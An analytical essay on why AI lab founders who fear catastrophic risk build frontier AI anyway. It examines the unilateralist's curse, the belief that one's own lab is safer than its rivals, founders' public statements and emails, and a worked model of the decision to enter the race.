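# Safety-motivated AI founders and the belief that one's own lab is safer than its rivals

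## The argument that optimists build dangerous technology, and the labs it seems not to fit

The few companies that build the most capable AI models are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, founded in 2015, Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, and Google DeepMind. In 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they continued to build AI models.

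One explanation is optimist selection, the tendency of a risky project to fall to the people who most underestimate its risk. Suppose a hundred people could start such a project, and they disagree about how risky it is. Those who think it deadly stay away, and those who think it fairly safe go ahead. The people running the project are then a skewed sample of informed opinion, even if nobody involved is greedy or careless. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the idea to AI. It argues that people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", which left the field to those who had found a way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

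### The unilateralist's curse

The standard formal treatment is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge the side effects too severe, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, and its decision affects the whole world.

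Their model has *N* agents who all want what is best for everyone, and each decides whether to take an action. The action's true value, *V*\*, is the same whoever takes it. Each agent estimates *V*\* with a private random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The action happens if even one agent takes it. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

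Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent will wrongly judge the action beneficial about 16% of the time, since the error has to exceed +1. The table shows what happens as more agents become able to act. The last column gives the average error of the most favourable agent, whose estimate decides whether the action is taken.

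| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Average error of the most favourable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.56 |
| 4 | 50% | +1.03 |
| 10 | 82% | +1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +1.87 |

People further down the table are no more reckless than those at the top. The group acts on its highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is usually the one who overvalued the goods. The average of the twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, and a majority vote would almost always stop the action.

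All this assumes that agents act on their first impression. A careful bidder bids low because winning is a sign of having guessed too high, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that a careful altruist can make a similar adjustment. An altruist's decision to act matters only if everyone else has declined, so they should consider what they can infer from those refusals. In a version of the model where the true value is uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that if everyone holds back out of deference, their inaction carries no information, so there is no longer a reason to defer. The essay finds an equilibrium in which agents with a favourable impression act only some of the time. As the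 group grows, the chance of a harmful action then levels off between zero and one instead of rising to certainty. The level depends on how accurate the agents are and how they weigh the two kinds of mistake, and a majority vote still does far better.

### Where the curse applies

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but held that people often don't need to worry about it. A researcher whose software flags a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch dangers. An entrepreneur whom most people expect to fail should often try anyway, because a market economy gains from the few who turn out to be right. In both cases, society already has a system for dealing with over-optimistic individuals. Armstrong thought the curse mattered where no such system exists: for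 disasters so rare that no one has prepared for them, in badly regulated areas, and with new technologies. Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories.

That was ten years ago, and some formal coordination now exists. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) observes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the labs develop. An optimist can therefore still go faster than the others think wise.

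The historical record is a more awkward problem for the argument. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents hold back from acting alone, but they concede that the world might not be better off if people had followed it throughout history. Much of what now counts as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas wrote more bluntly that the principle could be read as telling Galileo to obey the Church, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation".

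The draft offers two possible explanations for humanity's good record with science. People in the past may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse was a useful counterweight, in which case removing it could do harm wherever that deference survives. Or humanity may have been lucky. Its many gambles on science may amount to one big bet that happened to turn out well, in which case the record gives no reason to keep betting. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, takes the record at face value. It argues that where real caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harms and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. That last claim fits AI poorly, because people who describe themselves as acting for humanity's benefit run some of the leading projects. The record is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody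 would be alive to consult it if a gamble had killed everyone.

### Founders who were already worried

If optimist selection explained the frontier labs, their founders should think the danger is small, but some plainly do not. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces the worries of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, back to a debate in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei has since put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg once answered a question about human extinction with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". People who thought the risk negligible would not talk like this years before they had anything to sell. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks why people at the labs do this work if they think it could destroy the world. The idea that labs select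 for people who think the risk is low cannot, as it stands, be the answer.

A defender of the argument could reply that founders only need to be more optimistic than the people who stayed out. This reply has some merit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and now warns about AI full-time, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. *Making Sense of the Death Race* treats Amodei's range as far too low, and adds that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

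The reply is only partly convincing. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Alexander also cites, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The questions differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Amodei looks closer to the middle of the profession than to its optimistic end. The reply also has a gap in its logic. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can give that as the reason for going ahead, but someone who thinks it is one in five needs some other belief to justify it, even if the true risk is four in five.

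### Two different beliefs

The obvious explanation is a belief about rivals. A lab's absolute risk belief is its estimate of how likely its AI, or anyone's, is to cause a catastrophe. Its comparative safety belief is that a catastrophe is less likely if it leads than if a rival does. Suppose one founder puts the risk at 1% whichever lab leads, while another puts it at 20% if their own lab leads and 30% if a rival does. The first is an optimist who builds because the danger looks small. The second thinks the risk is at least twenty times higher, but has a reason to build that the first lacks, which is the ten-point difference, or safety gap, between their own lab leading and a rival leading. Safety-motivated labs are those whose founders gave the danger of advanced AI as a main reason for starting them, and these founders have often reasoned roughly as the second one does.

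A safety-motivated founder is also different from a fatalist. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an engineer who expects disaster whatever anyone does, sees no difference in safety between labs, and takes the salary in the meantime. Both may say "someone else will build it anyway", but only the founder thinks that taking part makes people safer.

The published version of the unilateralist's curse does not cover a founder who believes their own lab is safer than its rivals, because it assumes that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. One of the paper's historical cases fits this assumption poorly. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and what he told his colleagues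 set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues present this as a possible instance of the curse, but Rotblat acted because he had come to think it would be worse for Germany to have the bomb alone, not because he thought the bomb harmless. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, so if he made a mistake, it was about the rival.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this motive "benevolent preemption" and identifies it with the unilateralist's curse. The match is looser than Tan suggests. The curse arises when actors make different private errors and the one with the most favourable error acts, but Tan's model has no such spread of errors. The model does show how fear combines with the belief that a rival is less safe. For someone with that belief, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason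 to build the technology first, whereas fear would restrain someone who was simply optimistic about the technology, if they came to feel it.

Selection can still operate among such founders, but it would favor those who think their lab is much safer than its rivals, rather than those who think the absolute risk is low.

### How either belief could speed things up

Acceleration here means advanced AI arriving sooner than it otherwise would. A belief can cause this by leading a new lab to enter the field, an existing lab to go faster, or a lab to stop later than it would have.

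An optimist who starts an AI company because the technology looks safe enough and a safety-motivated founder who starts one because the existing companies look unsafe both add a competitor to the race. In Gan's economic model of the race, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided the total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. If each new lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may ease off somewhat, but the combined risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

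The second route is pace, because a lab can only keep a less careful rival out of first place by staying near the front, which means matching the rival's speed. It is hard to know how much speed is at stake. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a rule binding all of them would lengthen this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months as an assumption from another group's scenario, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one. The labs in Gan's scenario also race only for profit, and a belief that one's own lab is safer would add to that already strong commercial motive.

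The two beliefs differ most in practice over when to stop. If new evidence shows that AI is more dangerous than anyone thought, a plain optimist who accepts it no longer has a reason to build, but a lab that believes it is safer than its rivals may still have one, because the evidence applies to them too. If both of the second founder's estimates rise by twenty points, to 40% and 50%, the safety gap is still ten points. Gan's model lends this founder some support, since rivals slow only part of the way when one lab holds back, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. But every lab can make the same argument, and then nobody stops. Bostrom and colleagues describe a mirror image of their curse, in which any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everybody. A joint pause is an example, because it ends when the lab that values it least leaves, and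 a lab convinced that it is the safest may leave readily.

None of this shows that founders are wrong to believe their own lab is safer. Labs differ, and one may well be safer than the others. But two labs that each believe they are the safer one cannot both be right, and a founder can be wrong in good faith. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that people who start from different beliefs and choose whatever looks most likely to succeed will tend to choose things they have overrated, and will too often expect to outperform others. Consistent with this, four studies of students and managers in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found that choosing among uncertain options left people overoptimistic about the ones they picked. This overoptimism does not require wishful thinking, though neither paper studied AI labs.

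The belief that one's own lab is safer can also be self-serving, because it lets people do profitable and prestigious work they already wanted to do. That would be a reason to check the belief carefully, but it would not make it false. Even if the belief were true, that would not settle whether the lab should exist, since a lab can be safer than its rivals and still raise the danger for everyone by speeding up the race. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about how the labs behave, including whether a lab that calls itself safer takes more care than its rivals when doing so requires sacrifices.

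## What founders and lab leaders have said about their own risk and their rivals'

The founders of DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. DeepMind's founders had no serious competitor, but the others did, and what they wrote about those competitors is the most direct evidence that they believed their own labs were safer.

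### DeepMind

Before DeepMind existed, Shane Legg ended a 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, with a warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and with the hope that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 online interview, Legg put the chance of human extinction within about a year of AI reaching human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

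DeepMind's founders gave AI's potential benefits, rather than that fear, as their reason for building it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who runs the company, usually described the aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, an aim that does not involve rivals. He has avoided giving a figure for the risk, but in 2025 he called it non-zero and probably non-negligible.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. *1843*, the Economist's magazine, reported in 2019 on a further agreement that would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. These terms suggest that the founders did not fully trust Google. But the terms concern who controls the technology and how it is used, so they don't show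 that the founders thought other researchers would be careless.

### OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator (YC), wrote on a public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC could start a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up so that the technology belonged to the world.

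The argument in this email barely depends on how dangerous AI is. It should persuade anyone who thinks that AI is unstoppable and that Google is the wrong owner, whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

OpenAI's founders objected to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, largely because they feared how much power it could gain. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". By then they had a similar fear about Musk, and wrote in an email that his proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk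 reveals internal turmoil*.

A rival lab might be less careful and lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. These emails are mostly about domination. Outsiders can test how carefully a lab works, but they have no good way to test what its leaders would do with enormous power, so a lab's belief that it would use that power more responsibly than its rivals is much harder to check.

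Altman did plan some precautions. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that employment contracts would refer to the rule. In the founding announcement that December, the founders made a public version of the comparative claim. They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

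In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI said it worried that a race in the final stages of AGI development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

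This clause requires the other project to be safety-conscious, but not safer than OpenAI. That makes sense if racing is itself dangerous. Suppose OpenAI put the risk at 20% if it led and 22% if a careful rival did, and thought a close race would add five points to either figure. Helping the rival (22%) would then be better than racing and winning (25%), even though OpenAI was slightly safer. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides who qualifies, and a lab that distrusts its rivals may never find one that does. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capability, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

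### Anthropic

Dario Amodei has described leaving OpenAI in fairly mild terms. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, Amodei recalled a group inside OpenAI who were convinced that models would keep improving as they got bigger, but that size alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason for leaving, and said it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Neither account accuses OpenAI of recklessness, though people who leave to start a competitor usually expect to do better.

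Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well". The essay leaves open how large the risk is and whether making AI safe will turn out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the last case, Anthropic said its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent catastrophe and to raise the alarm. Its planning for that case suggests that the founders did not start the lab because they thought the danger was small.

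The clearest comparative statement is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to think and behave. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, the company would rather see labs that care about safety in the lead than leave the frontier to "developers less focused on safety". This is close to Altman's reasoning in 2015, except that the main fear is carelessness rather than domination. It is also a slightly weaker claim than "we are the safest". Anthropic wrote the plural "labs", so the bet would also succeed if another safety-focused lab led. Taken literally, the argument gives Anthropic no reason to race against an equally careful lab.

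Anthropic has also given reasons for existing that involve no comparison with rivals. In *Core views*, the company says a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier models, because some dangers and some remedies may appear only in the most capable systems. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, says the whole safety plan depends on access to frontier technology, so running short of computing power, botching a major training run or missing a change in methods would damage the safety work too.

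The other reason is the "race to the top", Amodei's name for a strategy of leading in capability so that rivals copy the leader's safety practices. A lab at the frontier shows that a precaution is workable, and competitors then adopt it to avoid looking worse to customers, recruits or regulators. Amodei restated the idea in October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct seemed to contradict its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei wrote that a company has far more of this kind of influence when its own models are among the most advanced. Calvin had quoted a blunter comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

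Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business, and that much of what Calvin criticised followed from a theory Anthropic had held for years. If leading is what makes the safety work effective, then almost anything that helps the company lead counts as safety work. An outside observer then can't tell a lab following this strategy from one that simply wants to win, except when leading and safety conflict.

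In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. The cover pages of its *Form S-1* (2026) state that Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They also describe an independent trust that will elect most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders that will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they could overrule the trust with the employees' support. That is reassuring for anyone who thinks these particular people make Anthropic safer, but less so for anyone who worries about them as Brockman and Sutskever worried about Musk.

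The filing describes rivals mainly as commercial competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz also read the filing as making any slowdown depend on what the rest of the industry does. The safety and business arguments therefore both support staying in front, at least until some outside rule binds everyone.

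### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and later that year he launched xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20%.

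Musk accused rivals of both carelessness and bad aims. He said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously, and that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which he regarded as teaching them to lie. His unusual argument for xAI was that an AI built to seek the truth and understand the universe would keep humans around, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. His belief that xAI is safer than its rivals therefore depends on a theory about an AI's goals, which could be wrong even if xAI tested its models more carefully than anyone else. At a product launch in July 2025, Musk also gave a reason for building AI that was unrelated to safety. He thought AI would probably turn out well, but even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

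Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said having a single goal and no product cycle would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They named no competitor and put no probability on the risk, but they were clearly contrasting themselves with labs that have products to sell.

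### What the estimates leave out

Published estimates of the danger are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's 10 to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei gave that range in an October 2023 podcast interview as the chance of anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including people or governments misusing AI. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that such figures typically refer to human extinction this century, and distinguish them from the chance of extinction once AI can do all economically valuable work. Legg's 2011 answer was an estimate of the second kind, limited to about a year after AI reaches that level.

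A worse problem for comparing labs' safety is that the estimates don't depend on who leads. Calculating a safety gap requires one estimate of the risk if the founder's lab leads and another if a rival does, but founders have generally published a single overall figure. Suppose a founder puts the overall risk at 20% and thinks their lab has an even chance of leading. Their estimates could then be 19% if their lab leads and 21% if a rival does, or 10% and 30%. The lab's lead would lower the risk by two percentage points in the first case and by twenty in the second. Both pairs give the same overall figure, so a high published estimate is no sign of a large safety gap.

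### Four reasons for building

Besides the benefits they hope for, founders have given four reasons for building a technology they fear. They say that they are more careful than others, that someone worse will lead if they don't, that safety research needs frontier models, or that leading the field gives a lab influence over its rivals and the law. The table lists these reasons alongside what each lab's leaders have said about the danger and their rivals.

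| Lab | Absolute risk | Rivals | Reasons for building |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg, 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"; Hassabis, 2025: non-zero | Little at the founding; limits on Google's use in 2014 | Mainly benefits |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, no figure | Google should not be first; fear of a dictatorship | Someone worse; more careful; influence |
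| Anthropic | Amodei, 2023: 10–25%; 2025: 25% | Some developers are "less focused on safety" | All four, and benefits |
| xAI | Musk, 2024: about 10–20% | Google careless; OpenAI's models taught to lie | Someone worse; safer design; curiosity |
| Safe Superintelligence | No widely reported figure | Commercial pressure on other labs | More careful |

Only the first two reasons are comparative safety beliefs. "We are more careful" is a claim about one's own lab that outsiders can, in principle, check by looking at the lab's practices. "Someone worse will otherwise lead" adds a claim about what would happen if the lab didn't exist. That claim can be false even when the lab is more careful, if the worse rival was years away from success or was continuing mainly because it had competition. Altman called AI unstoppable in a 2015 email to someone who was about to help fund another project to build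 it.

A founder could hold the other two beliefs, that safety research needs frontier models and that leading the field gives a lab influence, while thinking their lab no safer than anyone else's. The first would lose its force if researchers could learn as much from smaller models, or if other labs gave them access to their best ones. The second depends on whether rivals and lawmakers follow the leader. Commenting on *Core views* in *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how it would deal with governments.

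The race to the top still has to start from a belief that one lab is safer than others, since copying Anthropic's practices helps only if they are better than what rivals would do otherwise. But as rivals copy more of them, the safety gap shrinks and it matters less who leads. If the race to the top succeeded completely, a lab could no longer argue that it must lead because someone worse would lead instead. A lab that says it has greatly raised its rivals' standards, and also that it must stay ahead because those rivals are dangerous, needs to explain which of their practices are still so much worse.

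### Great hopes as well as fears

Most of these founders also expect enormous benefits. Anthropic told investors that AI, if managed well, could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a century of medical progress happening in a decade or less. Musk puts the chance of ruin at 10 or 20%, so he thinks humanity will probably avoid it.

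Someone with hopes like these might accept a high risk without holding any view about rivals. Growiec and Prettner model a planner who, on humanity's behalf, weighs fast growth under AI against the chance of extinction. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. The result reverses only if there is no upper limit to how much people can gain from greater wealth. A founder who accepts the model's usual assumptions and puts the risk at 10% or more therefore can't easily justify building AI by its benefits alone. They would also need to argue that AI is coming anyway and that their own lab makes a bad outcome less likely.

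The founders' wording gives some hint of which motive matters more. Altman in 2015 and Anthropic in 2026 both argued that *if* AI is coming anyway, it is better that they build it. A founder who meant this condition strictly would stop, or at least slow down a great deal, if every rival disappeared. DeepMind's original aim has no such condition, and neither do the benefits that Anthropic described to investors. People can hold both motives at once, and may not know which one would be enough to keep them going.

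### Marketing or conviction

Founders and labs wrote nearly all of their public documents to win people over, using founding announcements to recruit staff, essays on strategy to reassure supporters, and prospectuses to sell shares. Their private emails are better evidence of what they believed, but have the same problem to a lesser degree. Altman's 2015 message, for example, was a pitch to Musk, a wealthy man who already distrusted Google. The released emails are also a selection, because OpenAI and Musk each had a case to make. Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a contract by putting profit ahead of the public good, and OpenAI published emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself.

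A cynical reader would say that talk of catastrophe is marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful and the company responsible, and invites rules that large companies can afford better than small ones. Some of the emails support this. Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that in June 2015 Altman proposed holding back a letter calling for AI regulation until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all". In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI could eventually stop sharing its science, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's founders therefore knew that at least one of its public principles was partly a hiring tool.

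Lansing (2026) makes a similar case about Anthropic in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, arguing that loudly warning of danger is good publicity and that the company wants regulation on its own terms. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, endorsed the much weaker SB 53 in 2025, and quietly promoted its own bill in Congress in 2026. The SB 1047 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The draft federal bill is stronger evidence. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

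Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence either way about what its founders believe. In it, the company acknowledged concerns, including from people inside the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning could be there whether or not the founders believed it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing gave the public little information about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and seemed to be playing the danger down. That also counts against the cynical view that the company stresses danger to sell shares, since it would then presumably have stressed it more in the prospectus.

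The better evidence against cynicism is that some founders had these worries before they had a company to promote, and that acting on them has cost money. Legg's thesis came out two years before DeepMind existed, and Amodei's worries also predate Anthropic. In replying to Calvin, Amodei listed steps Anthropic had taken in the past year at commercial expense, including strict filters on biological information, support for controls on chip exports and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice.

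Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. The refusal is hard to explain as marketing. It shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, though this principle concerned how customers use AI. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would give up its place at the frontier, which would be a larger sacrifice.

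The cynical reading explains when and how loudly founders speak better than it explains why they were afraid in the first place. Their fear of AI looks real. There is less evidence that they formed their views of rivals independently, because those views tend to appear in the same documents as requests for money or staff. Altman's distrust of Google, for instance, appears in the email that proposed starting a competitor. Matuschak also complained that Anthropic had not discussed in *Core views* the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. A founder under that pressure can sincerely believe their lab is safer and still have had little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

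## A worked model of the decision to build

A lab that is safer than its rivals can make the world more or less safe, depending on how much safer it is, how likely it is to lead, and how much it speeds up its rivals. The model below combines these factors, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple. It is an illustration, not a published result.

### The plain optimist's calculation

A plain optimist compares building AI with nobody building it. Suppose the world gains *B* if AI goes well and loses *L* in a catastrophe, which has probability *r*. Building is worth (1 − *r*)*B* − *rL* on average, which is positive when *r* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the optimist should build when the risk is under 10%.

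Where this cutoff falls depends heavily on how people value wealth and survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and worked out how long people should use it. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to between 2% and 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start. Jones made up both yearly figures. Jones also found that people might accept much larger risks if AI lengthened their lives as well.

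With other assumptions, Growiec and Prettner get a limit of 0.28% for a risk that arrives all at once. In the formula, a limit of one in three means a catastrophe is twice as bad as success is good, while a limit of 0.28% means it is about 356 times as bad. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to build. A founder who puts the risk at 20% could be building for the plain optimist's reason, if they value the benefits highly enough.

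### The safety-motivated founder's calculation

Now suppose a rival will build the AI whatever the founder does. The world then gets the benefits either way if things go well, so *B* and *L* drop out, and the founder only has to ask which choice makes a catastrophe less likely. That depends on four quantities:

- *rR* is the risk of catastrophe if the rival leads.
- *rS* is the risk if the founder's own lab leads.
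- *w* is the chance that the founder's lab leads, if it joins the race.
- *d* is the risk that its entry adds by hurrying everyone.

If the founder stays out, the total risk is *rR*. If they join, it is *w* × *rS* + (1 − *w*) × *rR* + *d*. Joining therefore lowers the risk when

*w*(*rR* − *rS*) > *d*.

The term in brackets is the safety gap. Suppose the risk is 30% if the rival leads and 20% if the founder's lab leads. Suppose also that the founder's lab has a 40% chance of leading and that its entry adds three percentage points of risk. Entering then removes four points (0.4 × 10) and adds three, so the total risk falls from 30% to 29%. The founder has done some good, though much less than the ten-point gap might suggest.

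If the founder has underestimated the risk under their own lab by only eight points, and it is really 28%, joining removes just 0.8 points from the total risk and still adds three. The lab then raises the total from 30% to 32.2%.

With these values of *w* and *d*, the safety gap has to exceed 7.5 points for joining to help. A less competitive lab needs a bigger gap, and one with a 10% chance of leading would have to be perfectly safe just to break even. A founder who is right about safety can therefore still raise the total risk by overrating their chance of winning. If the chance is 20% instead of 40%, the ten-point gap removes only two points of risk, and the total rises to 31%.

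### Selection on the safety gap

Suppose ten people are each considering founding a lab, and none of the labs would actually be safer than the rival. Each person misjudges their own safety gap by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of five points. Each founds a lab if they estimate a gap of more than 7.5 points. Any one of them has only a 6.7% chance of making an error that large, but the chance that at least one of the ten founds a lab is 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰, or about 50%.

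| Possible founders | Chance that at least one enters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 97% |

This is the unilateralist's curse, applied to the gap in risk between a founder's lab and its rival instead of the absolute risk. The founders who enter believe, on average, that their labs are 9.7 percentage points safer than the rival. The first to enter raises the total risk from 30% to 33%, because their lab adds three points and removes none.

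All ten could correctly estimate the risk under the rival at 30%, so a survey of how dangerous they think AI is would not distinguish those who enter from those who stay out.

The problem remains even if the ten are somewhat safer. Suppose all ten really would be five points safer than the rival, which is still less than the 7.5 they need. Each now has a 31% chance of overestimating the gap enough to enter, and the chance that at least one will is 97%. The first entrant does less harm, one point instead of three, but that harm is much more likely.

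A founder who knew all this could correct for it. Suppose founders' true gaps vary around zero about as widely as their errors do. Then, on average, half of any estimated gap is error, so a founder who estimates ten points should expect a true gap of five, and should enter only if the estimate is above 15. But it is hard to know how large one's errors are. In the original curse, the action is worth the same whoever takes it, so other people's refusals are a warning. Here a founder can reply that the others stayed out because their labs really would have been less safe.

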